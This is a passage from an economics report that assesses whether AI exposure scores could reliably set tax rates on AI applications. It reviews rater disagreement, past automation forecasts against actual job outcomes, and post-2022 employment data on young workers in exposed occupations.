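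An authority could have a current model score the tasks again, but this changes the rater along with the technology. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors. The ranking also changed. Scores for public-sector roles from older and newer versions of the same model correlated at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, compared with 0.68 for two current models from different companies. These correlations are weaker than the British ones, perhaps because public-sector roles differ less from one another than jobs across a whole economy do.

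Newer scores aren't necessarily better for setting this year's tax, either. According to the Financial Times, GPT-4, the oldest model in the comparison by Yin and her co-authors, gave the ratings closest to measured use. Recent models' ratings may reflect what firms will do in 2028. If economists' exposure score rises from 10% to 80%, some of the increase reflects what AI can now do and some reflects a more generous rater, but the score doesn't show how much is due to each.

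### Combining, grounding and dating the scores

Yin considers exposure scores useful indicators of where capabilities are advancing fastest, but recommends reporting ranges and not basing any policy on one model's estimate. The simplest remedy is to average the ratings of several models. In the British study, a single model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of their variation reflected differences between tasks and the rest came from the choice of model. The average of all nine models had a reliability of 0.96.

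Henseke and colleagues warn, however, that the models probably learned from many of the same texts about AI and jobs, so they may share a bias that no panel of models can reveal. Ogut and Yin's method allows each score to stretch the true scale in its own way, but it can't detect a distortion common to all the scores either.

A plain average would blur scores that measure different things, so combining them requires another approach. Lund and colleagues describe work by Morgan Frank and others on a decade of exposure measures, some of which were negatively correlated with one another. No single score predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well. A combination of five, weighted towards the most informative, had an R-squared of 0.298 and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already predicted. This is probably the most encouraging result for a levy, because unemployment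 is much closer to the harm than AI use is. But choosing the weights requires data on outcomes, so an authority could set them only after observing some of the damage.

In their earlier paper, Mouchel and colleagues say that scores should rest on outside evidence, be open to inspection and be revalidated regularly. They try to meet these requirements in their 2026 index. They store every output for readers to inspect, and their models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so others can repeat the exercise. They also date each new release and keep the old ones available for comparison.

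Grounding the ratings in news and research passages, adding information about the workplace, and including an instruction to look for bottlenecks lowered the mean task score from 0.465 to 0.311. These changes also raised the correlation with Claude use across occupations by about 0.06, but did not improve the ranking of tasks overall. Outside evidence therefore mostly changes the level of the scores, which a tax depends on, although the news sources are in English and cover offices much more than building sites. Regular releases of new scores also have a drawback for a tax, because a firm choosing software on a three-year contract would not know how much tax it would owe.

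### How far wrong the spread could be

These disagreements affect a levy mainly through k, the spread of rates that the government charges divided by the best spread. At k = 2 differentiated rates do no better than a single rate, and above 2 they do worse. An authority could easily get k wrong by calculating a rate per point from one set of scores and applying it to another. If the two sets differ only in scale, k is the spread of the second set divided by the spread of the first. The table calculates k for differences found in the studies. Its last column gives 2k − k², each schedule's gain over a single rate as a share of the gain from the best schedule using the same score.

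| Mismatch | k | Share of the gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 scores replaced by the 2026 index with model labels only, judging spread by the gap between the best- and worst-paid fifths of workers | 1.14 | 98% |
| A single rater with a reliability of 0.75, treated as free of error | 1.33 | 89% |
| Harm per point estimated with one rater's scores and 2.4 times too low for another's | 0.42 | 66% |
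| The same mismatch in the other direction | 2.4 | −96% |
| Rate worked out on Claude-based scores, applied to ChatGPT-based ones | 0.2 | 37% |
| Rate worked out on ChatGPT-based scores, applied to Claude-based ones | 4.9 | −1,400% |

The 2.4-fold rows assume the effects in Yin, Vu and Persico's study are per point of score. The first row is favorable to a levy because the average score fell in that update while the gap between well-paid and badly paid work hardly changed. The last row is an extreme case because its two sets of scores also differ in how finely they divide up work.

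An authority can avoid this kind of mismatch by estimating harm with the same scores it uses to set rates, and re-estimating it whenever the scores change. Ogut and Yin's results suggest how much this helps. When they put six scores on a common scale, the five that share a factor gave similar employment effects, from −0.262 to −0.197. The eleven-fold range they report across all six comes from Webb's score, which gave an effect of +0.023.

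Even so, the size of the effect remains uncertain. Their combined estimate is −0.239, with an interval from −0.419 to −0.064, and they don't interpret it as the effect of AI because the trends they compare had already diverged around the pandemic. Even if it did measure harm, an authority that based its spread on −0.239 would have k = 2 if the true figure were about −0.12, well inside the interval, and k = 3.7 if it were −0.064. A spread just over half as wide would keep k at or below 2 throughout the interval, and would still capture 78% of the possible gain if −0.239 were right.

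Narrowing the spread protects against misjudging the size of the effect but not its direction, which must be wrong for some raters in the county estimates or for one of Claude's two channels.

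## Past automation waves: did earlier scores predict job loss?

Researchers scored occupations for automation long before chatbots existed, and enough time has passed to compare those scores with what happened to employment. The comparison can mislead because some scores were made before the outcomes were known and others after. Frey and Osborne published their probabilities in 2013 and could not have known employment in 2018. Economists who rate how routine an occupation is, or match it to old patents, mostly knew already which occupations had shrunk, and could keep the measure that distinguished those from the rest. A legislature writing a schedule of tax rates must also act before it knows the outcomes, so forecasts are the better guide to how its schedule would do.

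### The forecast that 47% of jobs were at risk

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was at least 0.7, which put 47% of American jobs at high risk. That share depends heavily on the threshold. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that it would be 64% with a threshold of 0.5 and 31% with a threshold of 0.9.

Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, and they looked ahead a decade or two, so their forecast can't be fully judged yet. But if their automation probabilities matter to workers, employment should have grown more slowly in occupations with high probabilities. Coelli and Borland tested this in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving more weight to larger ones. On average, occupations with a probability of 0 grew by 13% and those with a probability of 1 by 6.4%. The difference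 was in the expected direction and statistically significant, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in employment growth (R-squared of 0.024). High-risk occupations as a group still grew by about 7.4%.

Because employment changes for many reasons unrelated to automation, a fairer test compares how different measures perform on the same jobs. Sorting occupations into four groups, by whether the work is routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual, gave an R-squared of 0.082. Adding Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities raised it to 0.084.

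Some of the errors were large. Frey and Osborne put personal care aides at high risk of automation, but the number of aides grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years. The machine learning researchers who labelled the first 70 occupations marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising managers. Frey and Osborne had also named manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their probabilities were higher for work that needs more of it.

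If a legislature in 2013 had taken the forecast literally and expected every high-risk job to disappear over 20 years, a quarter of them in the first five, it would have set tax rates for a 25-percentage-point gap in job growth between high-risk occupations and the rest. The actual gap was 3.5 points, so the spread of rates would have been about seven times too wide. The high-risk label had an R-squared of 0.012, so the formula R² × (2k − k²), where k = 7 is how many times too wide the spread was, gives 0.012 × (14 − 49), or −0.42. The schedule would have done worse than a single rate, by 42% of what perfect rates could have gained over that single rate. Slower job growth is a rough measure of harm, but even half that spread would have been worse than a single rate.

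In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation cite as in danger. Together they grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, while all jobs grew by 6.6%. The group that earlier computing had barely touched, which includes truck drivers and fast food workers, grew by 13.9%. Customer service representatives gained 720,000 jobs, or 32%, and interpreters and translators grew by 49%. A 2008 tax on software aimed at either of these last two occupations would have applied to work that was growing fast.

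Handel's examples also include large declines, with employment falling by 51% among telemarketers and 41% among computer programmers. Both occupations had already shrunk by 30% or more in the previous decade, so extending that trend would have predicted the declines well without an exposure score. In 2008, the bureau had projected declines of only 11% and 3%.

Steep declines are rare, which makes them hard to target. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank by at least a quarter per decade, a pace that eliminates 44% of jobs in 20 years. Those occupations held 9% of jobs in 1999. If that share stayed the same and a high tax rate applied to 47% of jobs, at least four in five of the taxed jobs would be outside steeply declining occupations, even if the tax covered every such occupation.

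The most recent check supports the forecast slightly more than earlier ones did. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. The high-risk average includes fashion and other models, whose number rose by 131%. Without them, it would also have fallen by about 6%. The probabilities therefore separated fairly safe jobs from the rest, but did not distinguish high from moderate risk. Broady and colleagues chose occupations where AI is either very applicable or hardly applicable at all, so the result may not hold for jobs in between. Employment fell by 7% for customer service representatives and 9% for interpreters, after growing in the previous decade.

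### From 47% to 9%

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. Using a survey in which American workers described their own tasks, they estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and calculated a new probability for each worker. This put only 9% of jobs at high risk. Many people cite the figure as a correction, but Coelli and Borland think most of the drop occurred because the survey data distinguish only 39 broad groups of occupations, which blurs the differences between occupations.

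The headline numbers don't show which score ranks jobs better. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared both scores with American unemployment records from 2010 to 2020, using the share of workers receiving unemployment benefits in each state, month and major occupation group. Frey and Osborne's score had an R-squared of 0.001. The score by Arntz and her co-authors had an R-squared of 0.107, the highest of any single score.

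Benefit records can show job losses that do not appear in employment counts. Across states and occupations, an occupation's share of employment correlated only weakly (−0.13) with the share of its workers on benefits. Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, both rose. Employers might replace some workers with others who know the new tools, so that an occupation grows while its former members claim benefits.

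The combined model by Frank and colleagues, with an R-squared of 0.298, remains the strongest result for any set of scores, but they fitted it after the fact, using scores published as late as 2024 to account for unemployment in 2010. They also tested the model on held-back records. But they sorted workers into major occupation groups, of which the official classification has only 23, so these records probably covered the same groups as the rest. A dozen scores can come close to identifying 23 groups one by one, and some groups, such as construction, lose work every winter for reasons unrelated to technology.

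The model's weights would also make an odd tax schedule. With education, skills and region held constant, Frey and Osborne's score has a negative weight, so a higher probability of automation goes with fewer people on benefits. The scores for language models also have a small negative weight. Negative weights like these are common when a model includes overlapping measures, and they don't mean that either score would point the wrong way if used alone. But a legislator would have to explain why a higher risk score on Frey and Osborne's index lowers the tax on software that automates work.

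### Jobs that could move abroad

Alan Blinder, an economist at Princeton, had made a similar estimate for offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily people abroad could do the work, mostly by judging whether it required being in a particular place or meeting customers. Data entry scored 100. Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs could move within a decade or two, but declined to predict how many would. He called his scale "ordinal, not cardinal", meaning that it could rank occupations but could not support a tax of a fixed amount per point.

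Measures of offshorability agreed well compared with other exposure scores. In *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, Blinder and Krueger (2009) used a household survey to build several measures, and their three preferred versions agreed 70% to 80% of the time. All of them classed about a quarter of jobs as offshorable.

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's offshorability index with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable and for which Ozimek had data, 15 added jobs and 11 cut them, according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Together, the 26 occupations lost fewer than 200,000 jobs.

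The index had still measured something real. Working from home rose most in the occupations with the highest scores, so Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do at a distance. Employers mostly gave it to Americans in other places. (Ozimek wrote for Upwork, a company that earns its money from remote freelance work, but the job counts come from the Census Bureau.)

Wright (2013) studied American offshoring from 2001 to 2007 and found that the traits Blinder and others had listed helped predict which jobs moved. Offshoring displaced a substantial number of workers, but firms that saved money also hired more, and the net effect on workers was negligible. An index can therefore predict which work will move and still have almost no relationship with total employment. There would still have been displaced workers for a levy to help, since the people who gained jobs weren't necessarily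 those who had lost them.

### Measures built after the event

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, whose rules a programmer can write down, and assist them in others. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine work faster. They estimated that this could account for about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates after 1970. Autor and David Dorn later built an index of routine task intensity and found that areas with more routine work in 1980 adopted computers faster and had larger gains in low-paid service jobs by 2005.

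Economists built the older measures to describe changes that had already happened. Coelli and Borland's test covers later years, so it is also a test of how well those measures forecast. The routine index had an R-squared of 0.053, about twice that of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Employment in routine office and sales occupations grew by about 1% from 2013 to 2018, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Those three included routine manual work, much of it in factories, so only one of the two routine groups had the expected weak growth.

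Michael Webb ranked American occupations by how closely their tasks resembled patents for robots or for software, then compared the occupations' employment and wages in 1980 and 2010. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the robot ranking was associated with a fall of roughly 9% to 18% in an occupation's share of its industry's employment and 8% to 14% in its wages. For software, the falls were about 7% to 11% in employment share and 2% to 6% in wages. Webb then used these relationships to project the effects of AI, and a tax authority that set its AI rates from past automation would be making the same extrapolation. In the combined model by Frank and colleagues, Webb's robot score has the largest weight and his software score has a weight of zero, even though software is closer to AI than robots are.

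Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller also matched patents to tasks, but separated labour-saving technologies from those that augment labour, and followed individual workers through administrative records. Labour-saving technology was associated with lower earnings and more job loss for all workers in the exposed occupations. Augmenting technology raised an occupation's total employment, but was associated with lower earnings for older or highly paid workers already in it, because their experience lost value. A tax on labour-saving technology alone would not cover the technology associated with these workers' losses.

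An occupation can also add jobs while its pay falls. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect depends on whether automation replaces the expert or the simple part of a job. If it replaces the expert part, wages fall but more people can do the work. Navigation software, for example, makes it easier to become a taxi driver. Taxi drivers would appear to gain in a test based on job counts and to lose in one based on wages.

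Even a relationship that has held for a century may not carry over to AI. Liu and co-authors (2025) built measures of technology spanning almost two centuries and found that, throughout the twentieth century, new technology raised demand for occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Their model predicts that AI will do the reverse. Schaal similarly finds that his index of what AI could automate has no positive relationship with indices made before language models. If so, tax rates fitted to past waves would fall most heavily on the wrong occupations.

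The table compares the tests that reported how much of the outcome a score predicts.

| Score | Sample | Outcome | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities, tested by Coelli and Borland | 701 occupations, 2013–18 | Employment growth | 0.024 |
| Routine task index, same test | 666 occupations, 2013–18 | Employment growth | 0.053 |
| Four routine and non-routine groups, same test | 701 occupations, 2013–18 | Employment growth | 0.082 |
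| Frey and Osborne's probabilities, tested by Frank and colleagues | Major occupation groups by state and month, 2010–20 | Share of workers on unemployment benefits | 0.001 |
| Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's probabilities, same test | As above | As above | 0.107 |
| Twelve scores combined, same test | As above | As above | 0.298 |

In the four-application example, a score needed an R-squared of 0.14 to cover the extra cost of separate rates. No single score reached it. Because the outcomes are noisy, the true R-squared values for harm could be higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

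In one test, better information about adoption did not help predict job loss. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published vulnerability scores together predicted about 15% of the variation in automation. Increases in automation predicted neither pay nor employment. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows that there may be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots.

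### The same robots in two countries

Robots are the best-measured case, because an international trade federation counts installations by industry and country. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated the exposure of each American local labour market from 1990 to 2007 as

exposure = Σ (share of local workers in the industry) × (new robots per thousand workers in that industry).

If a tenth of an area's workers make cars, carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, the area's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. According to Schaal's summary, each extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, so this area would lose 0.4 points of employment and 0.84% of wages. If six in ten adults work, a thousand workers live among about 1,670 adults, so a 0.2-point drop means roughly three jobs lost per robot.

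Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner applied the same kind of measure to Germany from 1994 to 2014. Areas with more robots lost factory jobs there too, but gained as many in business services, so total employment didn't fall. Existing factory workers were no more likely to lose their jobs, though many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. Factory jobs disappeared because firms hired fewer young people.

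The German result is a problem for any exposure-based tax. The exposure measure was based on real installations of a mature machine that does a few known tasks, yet the outcome still depended on the country. A tax based on the American estimate would have charged German firms for about three lost jobs per robot, even though total employment hadn't changed. That total also hid harm to school leavers, which the exposure measure couldn't have revealed.

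### Telephone operators and bank tellers

In the 1920s telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves, in more than half of the national telephone network. Cities changed over at different times, and James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared those that had the new switches with those that didn't. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared when the switches arrived. Ten years later, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Girls who grew up later in the same cities were just as likely to find jobs as those who came before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring.

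A task-based score would have predicted the operators' job losses, since connecting calls was nearly the whole job and the switch did all of it. The switch harmed operators already in the job but not later generations, whereas robots in Germany spared existing workers and reduced hiring of new ones. The case for a levy on switches would have been strongest in the few years when existing operators were losing their jobs, which fits Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's conclusion that a robot tax should fade out as current workers retire.

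Bank tellers looked just as exposed when cash machines spread, since much of their work was counting out money. James Bessen found that the average city branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, and the number of city branches rose by 43%. The two changes nearly cancel out (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), and total teller employment held steady or rose slightly until about 2010. It has since fallen by roughly a third as customers moved to online banking.

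A tax authority that raised the rate on cash machines in 1988, based on a high exposure score, would have been wrong for two decades. The score might have looked right eventually, although a different technology caused most of the job losses. A tax has to apply in particular years, and exposure scores don't indicate when job losses will happen.

### Which AI applications resemble the successes

Task scores worked best for telephone operators, because the technology was finished, the task it took over filled most of the job, and the date of adoption was known city by city. Cheaper calls didn't create more work for operators, because the machine handled the extra calls too. For tellers, the technology was also finished and the adoption dates were known, but handling cash was only part of the job, and cheaper branches created demand for the rest of it. Industrial robots did a narrow task and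 their adoption was known, but they led to different outcomes under German and American employers.

The next table covers the applications used as examples so far, plus automated sales calls. Its judgments are rough, and a change in the product could alter any of them.

| AI application | Does its task fill most of a job? | Could a tax authority see adoption? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
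| Automated sales calls | Yes, for telemarketers | Mostly, from sales of the service | Telephone operators |
| Invoice-processing software | Yes, for some clerks | Partly, since it often comes inside accounting packages | Routine office work |
| Customer-service agent | For simple calls, not for disputes | Mostly, if sold as a separate product | Operators for simple calls, tellers for the rest |
| Coaching tool for representatives | No | Partly | Augmenting patents, with losses for some experienced staff |
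| Scan-marking tool for radiologists | No, about a third of the job | Yes, since regulators clear each product | Bank tellers |
| General-purpose chatbot | No single task | No, only total use | None |

An occupation's exposure score doesn't record most of this. A job with one large task that AI can do completely may score the same as a job with many tasks that AI can speed up a little. The operator's and the teller's outcomes came from that difference. A legislature could ask instead for the share of working time that the application takes over completely, a narrower measure that would give most applications a low score.

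The levy would then be accurate but small. Only 21 of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018 shrank by half or more per decade, and they held 1% of jobs in 1999. Telemarketing, the clearest case among his examples, had 342,000 jobs in 2008 and 168,000 in 2018, in an economy with about 160 million jobs.

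## Employment data since 2022: does AI exposure predict job loss?

Eloundou and colleagues published their exposure scores in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when nobody could know which occupations would shrink, so employment since then is a fair test of the scores. Exposure has so far predicted almost nothing about employment across the whole workforce. Employment of workers in their early twenties has lagged in exposed occupations, but economists disagree about how much of that lag AI caused.

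### The whole workforce

The largest American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. It follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 exposure scores and splits them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

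Unemployment has also risen about equally in exposed and unexposed work. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), uses the exposure index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. It finds that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 for the least exposed fifth. Massenkoff and McCrory used observed exposure, comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in records of Claude use. The unemployment gap between the two groups widened slightly, but they couldn't distinguish the change from zero. They estimate that their method would detect a change of about one percentage point.

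*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) tracked all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed.

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) find that occupations with larger increases in AI exposure had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. They asked AI models what percentage of each task AI could do at five stages of its development, so their scores rise over time. The score for customer service representatives goes from around 50% with early chatbots to more than 80% with reasoning models. Dominski and Lee then compared the winter of 2022–23 with the winter of 2024–25 in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The survey isn't designed to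 represent single occupations, so they kept only those with enough respondents, which may be one reason their result is more negative than the others.

AI could be eliminating many jobs per hour of use even where studies find no effect on employment, because people still use it for a small part of their work. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4% to 6% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of those hours. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) test whether employment data can exclude the extreme case, in which employers cut employment by the full amount of time saved. In an occupation whose workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, that would reduce employment by about 3.6%. Estimates from the household survey are consistent with a fall of up to 3.9%, so they can't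 exclude the extreme case. The calculation assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to observed exposure, which Meng and Chen could not confirm for individual occupations.

Each dollar spent on AI could therefore do considerable harm while total job losses remain too small to see in national statistics. The employment data can't yet distinguish this case from one in which AI does no harm.

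### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

In the ADP records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths, employment of the same age group grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 instead of 1.10 times its starting level). In July 2025, this gap was 15%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, much like that of others their age.

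The gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed occupations comes from less hiring rather than more departures. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

Massenkoff and McCrory found weaker signs of the same slowdown in the household survey. Each month about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation, and that share has been stable. The share who start one in a highly exposed occupation has fallen by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, hiring into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. Workers over 25 had no such decline. The unemployment rate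 of young people in exposed occupations stayed flat, but it could miss a hiring slowdown because the survey records no occupation for people who have never had a job, so they are in neither group. The people who weren't hired may also have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

### Relative gaps and absolute losses

The 19% gap measures how far young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the less exposed ones, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP firms in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 430 were in the rest. By June 2026, the first group had shrunk to about 507 and the second had grown to 473. The more exposed group was therefore 63 workers smaller than at the start, and 120 smaller than if it had grown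 at the same rate as the less exposed group. Total employment of the age group fell by only 20, to 980.

The relative gap may count some people twice, once as missing from exposed occupations and again as added to other work. Suppose that without AI both groups would have shrunk by 2%, to about 559 and 421. If AI then steered 52 young people from exposed occupations into other work, the numbers would be 507 and 473, as observed. The gap would still be 19%, but AI would have left nobody without a job. The harm would be whatever the 52 lost by taking different work, such as higher pay or better training. The number of such moves is unknown, but a levy that treated every missing job as destroyed would be too high if some of those workers found jobs elsewhere.

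Other data sources also show that young people in exposed work have fallen behind, but not that their numbers have dropped. In a second paper, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen use the household survey up to September 2026 and a government series based on employers' records up to the end of 2025. The employer series doesn't record occupations, so they score each industry's exposure by the occupations of its workers. The table compares their results with the ADP figures.

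| Data | Young, exposed | Young, other | Older, exposed | Older, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, ages 22–25 and 35–49 | −11% | +10% | +10% | +5% to +16% |
| Employer records by industry, ages 22–24 and 35–44 | −13% | +9% | +2% | +7% |
| Household survey, ages 22–25 and 30–49 | 0% | +8% | +9% | +4% |

In the household survey, employment of young people in exposed occupations stayed flat while other groups' employment grew. About two fifths of the gap that Meng and Chen calculate from this survey comes from fast employment growth among older workers in exposed occupations. The gap is about 12% when they compare national totals, but about 2%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they weight every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

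Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP payroll data with the American Community Survey, a larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data and 2 in the survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains part of it. ADP's clients also tend to be large firms, so a graduate they didn't hire may be working at a small company outside the sample.

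### Rival causes of the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, whose work Brookings summarises, found that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and argue that higher interest rates fit that timing better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. When they control for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stays at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. Their measure of sensitivity is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected offices. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau,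 using the employer records, attributes up to a quarter of the decline among young workers to monetary policy.

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. A 2022 change in American tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid it, which may have made programmers more expensive to employ. However, the gap is almost the same when computer occupations are excluded, and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded.

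The pandemic boom also extended beyond technology. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attach more weight to the remaining 17, because a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

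Remote work is a third possible explanation. New employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. But controlling for their measure of remote work narrows the gap in the ADP data only from 18 points to 15. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payrolls, which may be why the results differ.

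Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation weakens the result most, halving the gap from 18 points to 9. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which could explain part of the gap because exposed occupations hire many graduates. But AI may also be good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. The ADP data can't show which explanation is right. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the more exposed ones still did worse, and this pattern extends to workers aged up to 30.

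The choice matters a great deal for a tax. Suppose an authority had based the spread between its tax rates on the full 18-point gap. The table shows how well that spread would have performed if the gap remaining after each control were AI's true effect. As before, k is the spread charged divided by the best spread.

| Control | Remaining gap (points) | k | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
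| None | 17.9 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 1.2 | 97% |
| College graduates | 9.1 | 2.0 | 6% |
| All three | 8.0 | 2.2 | −53% |

With half the spread, the authority would still have achieved 75% of the gain if the 18-point gap were correct, and nearly all of it if the 8-point gap were correct.

Past recessions give a further reason to doubt the larger figure. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to employer records from earlier downturns. Employment of young workers in exposed industries fell behind by 15% around the 2001 recession and by 18% around the 2008–09 recession, compared with 16% in the recent period. Employers were not replacing workers with chatbots in 2001, yet a levy with rates based on such gaps would have raised the tax on office software after that recession.

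One difference from those recessions is that employment of older workers in exposed industries fell then but has risen slightly since 2022. The gap is also far outside the normal range for years without a recession.

### Testing the gap against adoption

If AI caused the gap, it should be larger at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this because Denmark keeps monthly records of every worker's job, hours and pay. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting and teaching, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked their answers to those records.

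Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations fell, as it did in the United States. But total employment and the hiring of young people changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard also ruled out average effects larger than 2% on individual workers' earnings or hours.

The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Firms may also hire less because they expect to use AI later, which would lower hiring at adopters and non-adopters alike. Some American evidence is consistent with a link to adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states with the highest Claude use for their size, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found slower junior hiring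 inside American firms that adopted AI. They inferred adoption from job postings, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that postings capture the use of general tools such as chatbots.

A plausible compromise, from SIEPR's review, is that other forces probably drove the drop in hiring around 2022, and that AI became a more credible cause as the models improved and more people used them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers wasn't notable until 2024. In the summary they published with the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their findings descriptive patterns, not causal estimates.

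### Automating and assisting uses

The most useful result for an application-specific levy comes from separating the ways people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to calculate each occupation's total AI use and the shares of that use that were automating and assisting. They then related these three measures to employment growth since November 2022.

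For workers aged 22 to 25, automating use of Claude had a clear effect on employment, but assisting use and total use did not. Their employment grew about 10 percentage points less in an occupation one standard deviation higher in automating use. The difference was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and too small to distinguish from zero at older ages. Assisting use was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers in their forties. Newer usage data, which include calls from other software, gave a similar estimate of 8 points for automating use.

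Before taxing an AI customer-service agent more heavily than an AI coaching tool, a legislator would hope to see scores that distinguish AI that replaces labour from AI that complements it. Most published scores don't make this distinction. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans leaves open which of the two AI does.

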